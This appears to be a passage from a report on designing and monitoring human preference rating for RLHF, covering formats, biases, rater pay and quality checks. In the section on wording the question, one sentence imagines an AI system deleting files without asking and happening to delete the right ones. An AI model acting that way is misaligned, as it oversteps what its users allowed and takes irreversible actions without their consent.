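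Different people used each format, so some of the conflict could have come from differences between the people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ruled this out by having the same 33 students do both tasks on the same items, at different times and in a different order. They used 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with two raters for each pair. In the table, two answers are compatible if they match or if at least one is "no preference". The last column is a version of kappa that treats a reversal as a bigger disagreement than a tie.

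| Answers compared | Same | Compatible | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two raters, both scoring | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two raters, both comparing | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| One rater's scores with the same rater's comparisons | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

A rater who switched formats gave the same answer about as often as two different raters who used the same format. Some of the 40% mismatch between formats is ordinary inconsistency, because people also change their answers when they see the same question twice in the same format. The study did not measure how much. The items that divided raters in one format were mostly different from those that divided them in the other (the correlation was only 0.2). A developer who discards "ambiguous" items will therefore discard some that are ambiguous only in the format used.

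Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than scores. This conflicts less with the aesthetic study than it seems to, because they derived each preference from two scores by the same person, so a rater's habit of scoring high or low canceled out. Comparisons are still the natural choice for training a reward model, which needs only the differences between responses. If a developer also wants scores, the same person should score both responses.

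Ranking several responses at once asks the rater to keep all of them in mind, so it suits short responses better than long ones.

The evaluation format also affects the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. If a developer trains and evaluates in the same format, the measured gain may therefore partly reflect the choice of format.

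### Strength of preference, ties and "cannot judge"

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert contrasts a five-point preference scale, whose midpoint is a tie, with an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Even when training ignores the strength of a preference, recording it helps to detect rater errors. If a rater judges the same pair twice and switches from slightly preferring A to slightly preferring B, the choice was close, but a switch from "A is much better" to "B is much better" probably means the rater misread something. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe one experiment in which raters found a continuous slider a little harder to use than a choice with an option to decline, but the system learned significantly more from the slider.

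"Tie" and "cannot judge" are different answers and need separate buttons. A tie means that the rater has read both responses and finds them equally good. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties from the training data on the grounds that a reward model can't learn from them, but the usual loss extends to ties easily. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write it in a form that splits a tie evenly between the responses:

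loss for a tie = −½ ln P(A preferred to B) − ½ ln P(B preferred to A)

The loss on a tie is smallest when the reward model gives each response a one-half probability of being preferred, so a tie trains the model to score the two responses equally. A "Cannot judge" answer gives no information about the rewards, so the developer should leave it out of training and send the pair to someone with the right knowledge.

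Without these buttons, a rater who sees no difference has to guess. The guesses average out to a tie only over many ratings, and each one is recorded as a real preference. An option to decline can reduce this noise, but it can also let raters avoid hard comparisons. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* marked between 0% and 25.7% of their pairs as ties, and those who marked more ties agreed less with the consensus. A sensible compromise is to allow both answers, define them in the instructions and check how often each rater uses them.

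### Order, blinding, length and sessions

People tend to favor the first or last item they see, and some bored raters click the same side every time. Suppose a rater would normally choose response A 60% of the time, but has a habit that adds 10 percentage points to whichever response is on the left. If A is always on the left, the rater chooses it 70% of the time. If the order is random, the rater chooses A 70% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right, which averages to the correct 60%. Randomizing the order keeps the habit from favoring either response overall, though the habit still adds noise.

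In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, raters preferred the response listed first in 43% of comparisons and the one listed second in 37%, probably because the first-listed responses were better. When raters saw the responses one at a time, the first-listed ones also received more top scores (23% against 16%). Randomizing the order would have distinguished a difference in quality from a position effect without a second experiment.

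Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which response, because someone who expects the newer model to be better may find reasons to prefer it. Removing the names isn't enough if a response mentions its maker or if one model is noticeably faster. Lambert points out that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent when it replies too quickly, so both responses should appear in full at the same time. He also asks, in a question inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whether the person who wrote a prompt should rate the answers, since that person may prefer answers that agree with them. Separating the two jobs is easy for single questions but awkward for conversations, which have to continue in real time.

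Some work has found that the length of a response sways raters. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer responses, with preferred and rejected ones both averaging 49.5 words, but the model could write at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the differences in length were small. If raters saw only pairs of equal length, the data would contain nothing about how length should affect the reward, and the reward model might learn an arbitrary preference. It is better to include some pairs in which the longer response is padded and others in which it contains more information, and to make sure that neither model always writes the longer one. Recording both lengths lets the developer check for a bias afterwards.

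There is little evidence on how long a rating session should last. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue among people giving feedback for reinforcement learning, although survey researchers have found that answers change considerably late in a long questionnaire. Earlier items can also affect how raters judge the next one, since a decent answer seems better after a terrible one. For both reasons, each rater should get a random selection of items in random order. If coding questions always come at the end of the shift, nobody can tell whether raters are worse at judging code or just tired.

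### Rater state

Random assignment matters most when the content affects the people who read it. Someone who has spent three hours reading accounts of abuse may judge the next response differently than they would have that morning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) proposed an audit for this effect in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They define a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-regulation under the conditions of the work. A rater state confound occurs when the recorded preference reflects that state rather than a stable judgment. Correlated rater state bias occurs when raters who share the same conditions shift together.

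Let p be the preference for response A among unaffected raters, f the share of ratings made in a shifted state, and δ the change in preference that the state causes. Then

observed preference = p + fδ

In one of the paper's illustrations, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, which turns an even split into 53 to 47. The reward model then learns a gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, the optimal policy would favor that kind of response by odds of 3.3 to 1. Collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of 53% more precise, and shared conditions reduce that precision. If 1,000 raters give one rating each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their ratings give as much information as 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48, independent ones. All these numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

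The paper's hypothesis is that strained raters come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately, without conditions, and are slow to move on to advice. One prediction is that this preference grows with a rater's cumulative exposure to distressing content. The other four concern the trained model:

- It should validate feelings most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and hardly more than usual on neutral ones.
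- Models trained with different groups of raters should differ most on the distressing prompts.
- Affected models should offer much more validation than redirection towards help.
- On prompts at the border between safety and emotional support, they should engage and not give a stock refusal.

The audit tests each model's outputs on 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases, with at least five responses per prompt. Software measures how early and how often a response validates the user's feelings, and how much it hedges or redirects. The audit rests on the assumption that a general effort to make a model warmer would raise validation on all kinds of prompt, while rater strain would raise it mainly on the distressing ones.

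Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not reported results yet, and even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a company might have deliberately trained its model to comfort people in distress. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for that model, so the pilot can test the measurements but not the effect on human raters. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, which are different jobs from comparing responses.

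Someone who runs a rating project can test the idea more directly than an outside auditor. If they assign items randomly and timestamp every rating, they can compare judgments on similar items made early and late in a session, or after many and few distressing prompts. Random assignment doesn't remove a shift in judgment, but it keeps the shift from affecting mainly whichever topic came last.

### Search engines and AI tools

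Even a rested and impartial rater can't judge a claim without knowing whether it is true. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that tools help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they built a family of reward models from public preference data that people and language models had rechecked. They gave the same raters three comparable sets of pairs, each under different conditions, and added the results to the training data of an existing reward model. That model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

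| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI models and rules for using them | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The often-quoted gain of 3.2 points is measured against the existing model. Giving raters both tools and guidelines added 2.8 points over showing them only the text. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.7-point difference between the first two rows could be due to differences in the data. The 2.1-point difference between the last two rows is much harder to explain that way.

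Under the full protocol, raters had to use a search engine whenever a task involved checking facts, and they used an AI model to run code and see whether it worked. They could ask AI models for help but had to make the decision themselves. (Many other projects forbid AI because raters might copy its answer.) Raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and discarded pairs they couldn't decide, including some with two requests for clarification that differed only in wording.

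Tools probably help most when there is something to look up. About three quarters of the pairs in the project's data had a fairly objective answer. On those, people without AI tools matched the project's verified labels 81% of the time, and people and AI models combined matched them 87% of the time. On subjective pairs, the figures were 76% and 77%. This comparison somewhat overstates the tools' benefit, because raters used them to produce the verified labels.

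Guidelines for individual pairs also have drawbacks. Language models drafted them in this project, so raters were partly applying a model's criteria for a good answer. Human checkers gave the guidelines an average rating of 4.03 out of 5. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such guidelines make raters more consistent but may fail to capture minority preferences.

### Training and the wording of the question

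Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how far a developer can change the standard people use to choose. Participants learned a simple driving game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared short stretches of driving. One car might pick up two coins but head away from the goal, while another collects nothing and drives straight towards it. The first car has more points so far, but the second has made better decisions. Reward learning can assume either standard, but it learns the wrong thing if people use the other.

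The experiments assigned people at random to a control group or to one of three kinds of influence:

- **Showing the numbers.** Some participants saw each car's points, or how far its driving fell short of the best possible. With about 40 people per group, both displays moved choices significantly towards the standard shown, although nobody told participants to use the numbers.
- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two measures and practiced with feedback. Both groups' choices moved significantly towards what they had learned. When other participants trained on one game and then rated a different one, the effect of learning to count points carried over, but the effect of learning to judge decisions didn't, perhaps because the harder calculation had tired them out.
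- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly but significantly towards points. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. Each group had nine people.

In a version of the game that involved chance, one question was meant to promote a third standard, but it significantly moved people towards judging by decisions. A developer therefore can't assume that a new wording will have the intended effect.

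Training raters to follow instructions is of little use if the instructions set the wrong standard. In one case, raters trained to count points did so reliably, but the system learned a worse reward function from their choices than from those of untrained raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the standard, since points earned in a short stretch of driving may not reflect enough of what matters in the whole game.

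These were small groups playing a game. The distinction between outcomes and decisions mostly disappears when raters judge a single answer to a single question, but it matters when they judge a long conversation or a task with many steps. For example, an AI system might delete files without asking and happen to delete the right ones. Raters need instructions on whether to count that as a success.

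### A pilot with 200 prompts

A pilot finds many of these faults cheaply. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data company as six weeks of weekly batches for about $500,000. The early weeks are partly for calibration, and more of their data is discarded than in later weeks. The pilot below needs 400 ratings, which would cost at most $280 at the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair that Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate for their own project.

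Take 50 prompts each on facts, coding, personal advice and borderline safety, with two responses to each from the models whose outputs raters will see in the real project. Ten raters do 40 ratings each, in two sessions of 20 on different days:

- 200 ratings cover every pair once.
- 100 give a second rater's judgment on half the pairs, 25 of each type.
- 100 show a rater a pair from their first session again, with left and right reversed.

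The researchers also rate the 100 shared pairs themselves, without seeing the raters' answers. They choose the limits before looking at any data, for example:

| Check | What it can reveal | Stop the launch if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed copies | Guessing, or choosing by position | Raters pick the same response fewer than 75 times in 100 |
| Agreement between raters, by type of prompt | A criterion that raters interpret differently | Any type falls below 15 in 25 |
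| Agreement with researchers | A misreading or shortcut that raters share | It is more than 10 points below raters' agreement with each other |
| How often the longer response wins | Judging by length | Raters choose it 15 points more often than researchers do |
| "Cannot judge" answers | Missing knowledge or tools | They exceed 20% for any type |
| First and last ten items of a session | Fatigue | Agreement with researchers drops by 20 points |

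Setting the limits takes judgment, but simple arithmetic can help. If careful choices always matched and all others were coin flips, an agreement rate of 75% would mean that raters were guessing on half the pairs. With 100 pairs, that rate has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a pilot this small will catch only large faults.

Suppose raters choose the same response in 82 of the 100 reversed copies. In the other 18, they chose the left side both times in 10 cases and the right side both times in 8. This nearly even split is ordinary inconsistency, whereas a split of 16 to 2 would have suggested that the layout was influencing their choices. The copies can later help assess individual raters, but ten per rater is still too few.

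Of the 25 shared pairs in each category, the two raters agree on 21 for facts, 20 for coding and 18 for advice, but only 13 for borderline safety, roughly what coin flips would produce. If raters' true agreement on borderline safety prompts were 75%, a result this low would turn up in only about one pilot in a hundred, so the safety part of the project can't start yet.

The researchers read the 12 pairs on which the raters disagreed and find that most compare a flat refusal with one that offers a safer alternative. Some raters had treated the two as equally unhelpful and chosen the shorter one. The researchers add a sentence saying that a safe alternative counts as help, write two worked examples, one for each outcome, and repeat the test on 50 new safety prompts. They use new prompts because raters might agree on the old ones only because they remember them.

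## Choosing, training and paying raters

Good instructions only help raters who have the knowledge and time to apply them. Someone who can't read Korean can't judge a Korean answer, however clear the criterion, and a native speaker with only thirty seconds to read it may not do much better. Developers influence both raters' knowledge and their time when they choose raters and decide how to pay them.

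### Kinds of rater

Raters from the open crowd pick up tasks on a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), usually for a fixed fee per task. Managed contractors stay with a project for weeks or months, often through an outsourcing firm. Subject experts have a relevant degree or job, or speak a relevant language. Developers can also have their own staff rate responses.

Raters' pay varies widely. UCLA Anderson Review describes a letter in which legislators cited an estimated median wage of $1.77 an hour on MTurk. In 2023, contractors who reviewed answers from Google's chatbot Bard earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more for specialists such as coders, lawyers and investment bankers.

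| | Can judge | Cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open crowd | Tone, clarity, everyday usefulness | Lowest | Rushing or guessing, because pay depends on volume |
| Managed contractors | The same, under long and detailed guidelines | Low to moderate | A misreading that the whole team shares |
| Subject experts | Code, science, law, less common languages | High | Rating outside their own subject |
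| Developer's staff | Whether a response is what the developer intended | Highest | Too few ratings, and a bias towards behavior they designed |

Readers can infer little about raters from the name of the vendor that supplied them. SOMO, a Dutch center that studies multinational companies, classes Scale AI as a crowdwork platform, where large pools of people work task by task. But Scale AI supplied hurried freelancers for OpenAI's 2019 summarization project and, six years later, raters with science degrees for NVIDIA.

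### How developers have screened raters

The best-known published screening tests date from 2022, when models were much weaker. The prompts for InstructGPT came from real users and were sometimes disturbing, so Ouyang and colleagues looked for people who would notice sensitive content and handle it well. Candidates went through four steps:

1. They flagged toxic, sexual, violent or political material in texts that the researchers had already labeled.
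2. They ranked several responses to users' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. They wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed tact, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The guideline was 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average grade of 6 on the third. The fourth had no score, so the team used judgment to make the final choice, without seeing candidates' names.

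The raters who passed still agreed with each other somewhat less often than the unscreened raters. But three of the four tests concerned sensitive content, so there was little reason to expect those three to improve agreement about which of two marketing emails is better.

A cutoff of 75% is also strict for judgments like these. In the 2020 summarization project, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so many of them could have failed such a test. Testing candidates on pairs that the researchers have discussed and settled is fairer. The test also has to be long enough. With 40 comparisons and a 75% cutoff, a candidate who agrees with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run fails about one time in six, and one who agrees 70% of the time passes about three times in ten. With 160 comparisons, the first candidate fails about one time in twenty and the second passes about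 one time in ten.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a much lighter approach at Anthropic. The company invited US-based MTurk workers with the "master" qualification to chat with its models and choose the better response at each turn. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of their conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied, because they expected good writers to be good judges too. They didn't select anyone by the quality of their ratings. When they checked the ratings afterwards, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time.

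If raters and researchers erred equally often and at random, 63% agreement implies that each group flipped nearly 25% of its labels. By the formula for random flips, Anthropic's roughly 162,000 comparisons would then carry about as much information as 42,000 error-free ones. That is still a lot of data, and the company had hoped that quantity and variety would make up for lighter checking. It had also let raters use their own idea of "helpful", so some of the disagreement probably reflected differences of opinion rather than mistakes. But some errors were clearly systematic. Raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, even though Anthropic had instructed them that lying isn't helpful.

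Selecting people by their writing was unusual. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard criteria, agreement with other raters and agreement with experts. Some evidence that agreement can stand in for accuracy comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an experiment in which people judged answers after reading AI models' arguments about them. The researchers selected judges partly by how well they matched the consensus, then checked their accuracy and found that it ranked people very similarly. Those questions had correct answers, though. On preferences, a test of agreement between raters would have passed the 2019 freelancers who all favored copying, while a test against the researchers' judgments could have caught them. (Personal traits barely predict who will rate inconsistently, so a test on the actual work is more useful than a résumé.)

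NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent practice in some detail. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions provided about 40,000 comparisons. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for tasks not in English. Three to five people judged each pair and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use language models.

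Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but they calculated it after filtering the ratings. For each pair, they kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five raters chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest ratings would produce perfect agreement from pure guessing. The effect is less extreme on NVIDIA's six-point scale. Wang and colleagues credit the filtering along with recruitment and supervision, but readers can't tell from the published figure how much each contributed.

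The project also found signs that a vendor can shape raters' answers. Raters from Scale AI mostly called one response "better", while raters from Translated, which handled the other languages, more often called it "slightly better". The prompts given to Translated's raters may have been easier to answer, but Wang and colleagues also suspect that Scale AI trained its raters to give stronger judgments. A developer who outsources the work should therefore ask to see the vendor's training materials.

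### Onboarding and feedback

OpenAI's book-summarization project shows how much support a hard rating task can need. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. Reading a novel took a rater more than 12 hours on average, so the team divided each book into about 200 short passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters could judge the summary at any step without having read the novel.

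Many of the raters had already worked on the 2020 project, and the team trained newcomers in a similar way. In 2020, as Stiennon and colleagues describe, new raters were paid to practice on a shared set of comparisons. On some, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Knowing the reason helps raters see what to check next time. If the researchers rejected a longer summary because it contained an invented detail, a rater who saw only their choice might conclude that shorter summaries are better. Raters stayed on if they met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers.

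Once the book project was running, raters often commented in detail on each other's work and could reply to the comments they received. A reply can show that an apparent mistake came from an ambiguous instruction, so that correcting the rater would be pointless. Raters and researchers also talked frequently on Slack, where an answer to one person's question can help everyone. The 2020 team had also held office hours and occasional video calls to discuss disagreements.

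Raters had to learn a rule about length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, they were to treat those numbers as budgets and choose the summary that used its budget better. Wu and colleagues found that length had an insignificant effect on judged quality, which suggests that the raters understood the rule. However, the project didn't test the rule's effect, because it had no comparison group working without it.

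Training can also work through an intermediary, though it may take months. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful responses, 70 full-time raters worked under the company AIJet and had no direct contact with the researchers. At first the two sides agreed on only 60% to 70% of items, differing over whether a wrong answer counts as harmful and how an assistant should discuss topics such as gun control. The researchers decided their criteria were too simple, and revising them raised agreement by about 15%. They also inspected every batch and accepted only those with at least 90% agreement. After two months, agreement had reached 88% to 92%.

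Some of that rise must come from raters learning the researchers' views on disputed topics. This helps if the developer wants to enforce a policy, but not if it wants to know what people think. It also makes experienced raters costly to replace.

### Piece rates and time limits

Paying raters per comparison rewards them for guessing. Suppose a comparison pays $1.50 and takes six minutes to judge carefully or one minute to guess. A careful rater earns $15 an hour. A rater who guesses on every fifth item averages five minutes per comparison and earns $18 an hour, 20% more. Their commitment rate η is 0.8, so each of their comparisons is worth only 0.8² = 64% as much as a careful rater's, though the developer still pays $1.50 for it.

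A fixed fee also means that raters earn less per hour when the task is slow. Anthropic's raters pointed out that one type of model was slow to respond, which cut their earnings, and the company raised the fee. Anthropic found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, although MTurk workers produced data much faster. OpenAI paid hourly on both summarization projects that had close supervision. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but rewards working slowly, so a minimum speed can be reasonable. Bonuses tied to test results can also reward care.

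A time limit can turn an hourly wage back into a piece rate. One rater at the outsourcing firm Telus described having five minutes to review a YouTube video that might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. On some projects at Outlier, a rating platform, raters got nothing for a task they hadn't finished within an hour. A rater with two minutes left would therefore earn an hour's pay by guessing, but nothing if they read carefully and ran out of time.

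Both accounts come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report on US data workers by TechEquity, an advocacy group, and AWU-CWA, a branch of the Communications Workers of America. The two groups surveyed 160 people online between April and July of that year and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and the sample includes content moderators and search raters as well as people who compare chatbot answers. The percentages therefore may not hold for the whole workforce.

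| Condition | What respondents reported | Plausible effect on ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Median of $15 an hour | Raters take on too many hours or leave |
| Waiting | 66% wait at least three hours a week for tasks; only 30% of respondents are paid for such time | Raters rush when tasks appear |
| Unpaid preparation | 53% get no pay for qualification tests and 26% none for training | Raters skim the instructions |
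| Time targets | 69% have them; over half of these say they are often too short | Raters guess on long items |
| Evaluation | 14% find the standards completely clear | Raters aim for speed, which they can measure |
| Suspension | 31% have been suspended, usually without pay | Raters play safe and hide uncertainty |

The last column is inference, since the survey didn't measure anyone's ratings. The report's claim that 87% are "regularly" assigned tasks they aren't trained for also needs care, because it seems to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never". A more informative figure is the 46% who said this happened at least several times a week.

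Errors caused by time targets could do more harm than the same number of random errors, because they occur mainly on long and complicated items. A rater who doesn't have time to finish reading two long answers may choose the better-formatted one. The same rater may be reliable on short items, so their overall agreement rate could still be high. Many raters skip such items instead, which leaves the developer with the least data on the responses that are hardest to judge.

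The book project suggests that developers could set such targets better by timing a few careful raters and setting different limits for short and long items. Wu and colleagues measured the work and estimated that reading a passage took 2.5 minutes and each comparison another 1.5. They then asked for three comparisons per passage, which spread out the reading time and reduced the average to 1.8 minutes.

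### Google's raters

Journalists have reported more on Google's raters than on most others. An organizer quoted by The Nation (2025) estimated that Google may rely on up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. The best-documented contractor is GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, which declined to comment for that article.

According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, Google told raters in late 2024 not to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, for instance in coding or mathematics. It had previously told them to skip such prompts. AWU-CWA and TechEquity add that, under the new rule, raters were to judge the parts they understood.

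Google replied, in a statement printed by Android Authority, that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. Feedback on style is useful as long as the company keeps it separate from judgments of accuracy. If a rater who knows no medicine gives a well-written medical answer a high overall score, that score is misleading. Bad ratings used only for measurement wouldn't train the model, but they could still lead the company to choose the worse of two versions.

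Some raters say they also lacked time to look things up. Andrew Lauzon, who worked at GlobalLogic, recalled instructions to ask Gemini about anything he didn't know and move on within five minutes. Raters who check a model's answers with the same model could approve its mistakes. Other workers described a contractor wasting expertise by hiring people with doctorates in biology and giving them the same tasks as everyone else.

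GlobalLogic dismissed Lauzon and many of his colleagues in 2025. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) put the number at more than 200, and AFP put it at almost 250. Workers allege that the dismissals were meant to silence protests over pay and conditions. When AFP asked OpenAI broader questions about data labelers, the company said it takes action when suppliers breach its terms.

Better-paid work can still be unstable. For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) interviewed four people who had trained AI through Uber. They earned more per hour than in similar earlier jobs, but two had recently lost the work.

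### Which conditions lower the quality of ratings

The evidence is strongest for the effects of raters' knowledge and instructions. In the Skywork experiment from the previous section, raters who could look things up produced clearly more useful data, so assigning people questions they can't check probably does real damage. Clearer criteria and closer feedback went with higher agreement in *BeaverTails* and in OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 projects, although several things changed at once in each case. Wu and colleagues also found that raters agreed less when the text they had to summarize was incoherent, which they couldn't fix by taking more care.

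The evidence on time pressure is weaker. OpenAI blamed its 2019 copying problem on raters who wanted to work quickly, and many US raters say their time limits are too short for accurate work, but neither is a controlled test. The mechanism is simple enough that a developer should still assume tight limits do harm until its own data shows otherwise.

The case that low pay makes feedback worse rests almost entirely on plausibility. The legislators who cited the $1.77 wage also wrote that poor conditions put the quality of AI systems at risk, but they didn't measure this. Anthropic noticed lower quality when it tried the general and international MTurk population, but it relied on spot checks, and those workers differed from its usual ones in more than pay. Satisfied raters also don't always agree with each other more. The 19 InstructGPT raters who answered an anonymous survey generally enjoyed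 the task and thought the pay fair, yet agreement in that project was ordinary. There are good ethical reasons to pay people properly whether or not it improves the data.

A developer could test time limits cheaply by setting a five-minute limit on a random selection of each rater's items. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement with researchers from 75% to 70% would require about 1,250 ratings under each condition, or somewhat more because ratings by the same person tend to be similar. At Skywork's upper estimate of $0.70 per pair, 2,500 ratings would cost $1,750, and the test would also take some of the researchers' time. Testing pay is harder because raters talk to each other and would resent earning less for the same work. It would be easier to raise everyone's pay in stages, starting with randomly chosen teams, and compare those teams with the others before the others get the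 raise.

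## Monitoring raters while they work

Screening and training show how well someone rates at the start of a project. Months later the same person may be tired, may have forgotten part of the guidelines, or may have learned how fast they can click before anyone objects. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists this kind of drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Developers mostly rely on four checks:

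| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review: an expert judges a sample of the rater's items again | Misread criteria, factual mistakes, shortcuts | Guessing, if most items are close calls; mistakes the expert shares |
| Known-answer questions: items with a clear answer, mixed unmarked into the work | Guessing, gross misunderstanding | Poor judgment on hard items; raters who recognize the questions |
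| Repeated items: the rater sees the same item twice | Guessing, even on matters of taste | Any mistake the rater makes consistently |
| Records of speed and answer patterns | Clicking without reading, always choosing the same side | Slow guessing; careful work to the wrong standard |

(A rater who hands the work to a chatbot may pass all four.)

### How many checks it takes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater by a single number, the commitment rate η, which is the share of items the rater judges with care. The rater's choices on the remaining items are coin flips. The company can't observe η, so it must infer it from how often the rater's choices match other labels for the same items.

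If they are compared with an expert's choices,

agreement with the expert = (1 + cη)/2

where c measures how clear-cut the items are. For a single item, c is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater would choose response A and q is the chance that the expert would. The formula uses the average over all items. If both people are certain to choose A, c is 1. If each would choose A 90% of the time, c is 0.64, and at 70% it is only 0.16. On a toss-up c is 0, and the two agree half the time whether or not the rater has read anything.

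For repeated items,

self-agreement = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is a careful rater's own inconsistency. With δ = 0.1, a rater who never guesses gives the same answer twice 95% of the time.

Suppose a company wants to tell a rater who guesses on a fifth of items (η = 0.8) from one who never guesses (η = 1), with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If the two raters' agreement rates are a and b, the usual normal approximation gives the number of items as

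n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

| Check | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Items needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 107 |
| Known-answer questions that careful raters get right 92% of the time | 92% | 84% | about 160 |
| Expert review, c = 0.54 | 77% | 72% | about 700 |
| Expert review, c = 0.3 | 65% | 62% | about 2,800 |

The gap between the two agreement rates matters most because n depends on its square. With c = 0.3, the gap is only three points, and measuring it takes thousands of items.

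### Expert review

A rater who does 1,000 comparisons a week would need almost three weeks to produce 2,800, and an expert would have to redo all of them. Values of c this low are realistic. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's raters about 63% of the time, which makes cη equal to 0.26. Agreement in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project was 77%, which makes cη 0.54, and an expert would still have had to check about 700 items per rater.

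Liu, Wang and colleagues give lower figures for the best possible case. They calculated a limit that no method of testing a rater from single ratings could beat. At that limit, bringing the combined error down to a reasonable level takes about 100 to 500 checks on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and far fewer on a Skywork dataset made up mostly of clear-cut pairs. These figures are compatible with the 2,800 because the error rates differ and the best case assumes that the tester knows exactly what share of careful people would prefer each response, whereas a real expert supplies one vote.

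Suppose that on every item 77% of careful people prefer the same response, and that the expert is just one more careful person. Then c is 0.3 and the test needs 2,800 items. If the tester knew which response the 77% prefer, the test would need only about 680. Experts can achieve part of this reduction by discussing items before they settle on a label.

The best-case figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the preference probabilities came partly from reward models and from GPT-4's scores. But even 100 to 500 checks per rater is a lot if the company wants to repeat the assessment every week. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts to do this could have them do the rating instead, but their work would also need checking.

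This is a good argument against using expert review to score individual raters, but a much weaker one against using it to check a whole team. By reviewing a few hundred items drawn from everyone's work, an expert can find that raters are rewarding copied sentences or misreading the rule on refusals. No other check can be used to find out why a rating is wrong. The expert learns most from reading the disagreements, ideally with a sentence from the rater explaining the choice.

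If the rater's and the expert's tastes are mostly opposed, c is negative, and working more carefully makes the rater agree with the expert less often. With c = −0.2, a careful rater agrees 40% of the time and one who guesses on everything agrees 50% of the time, so a company that ranked its raters by agreement with the expert would favor the guesser over the careful rater.

### Repeated items

Differences in taste between raters don't affect the repeat test, because it compares each rater's answers only with their own earlier ones. It also doesn't require an expert. A test of 107 items would take up about a tenth of a week's work.

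The main weakness of testing raters for consistency is that a consistently wrong rater passes. Someone who always prefers the longer response will give the same answer every time, and so will someone who has misunderstood the criterion. Raters who follow a bad rule are often more consistent than raters who think carefully about each choice. The raters who favored copied summaries in 2019 could have scored very well on such a test.

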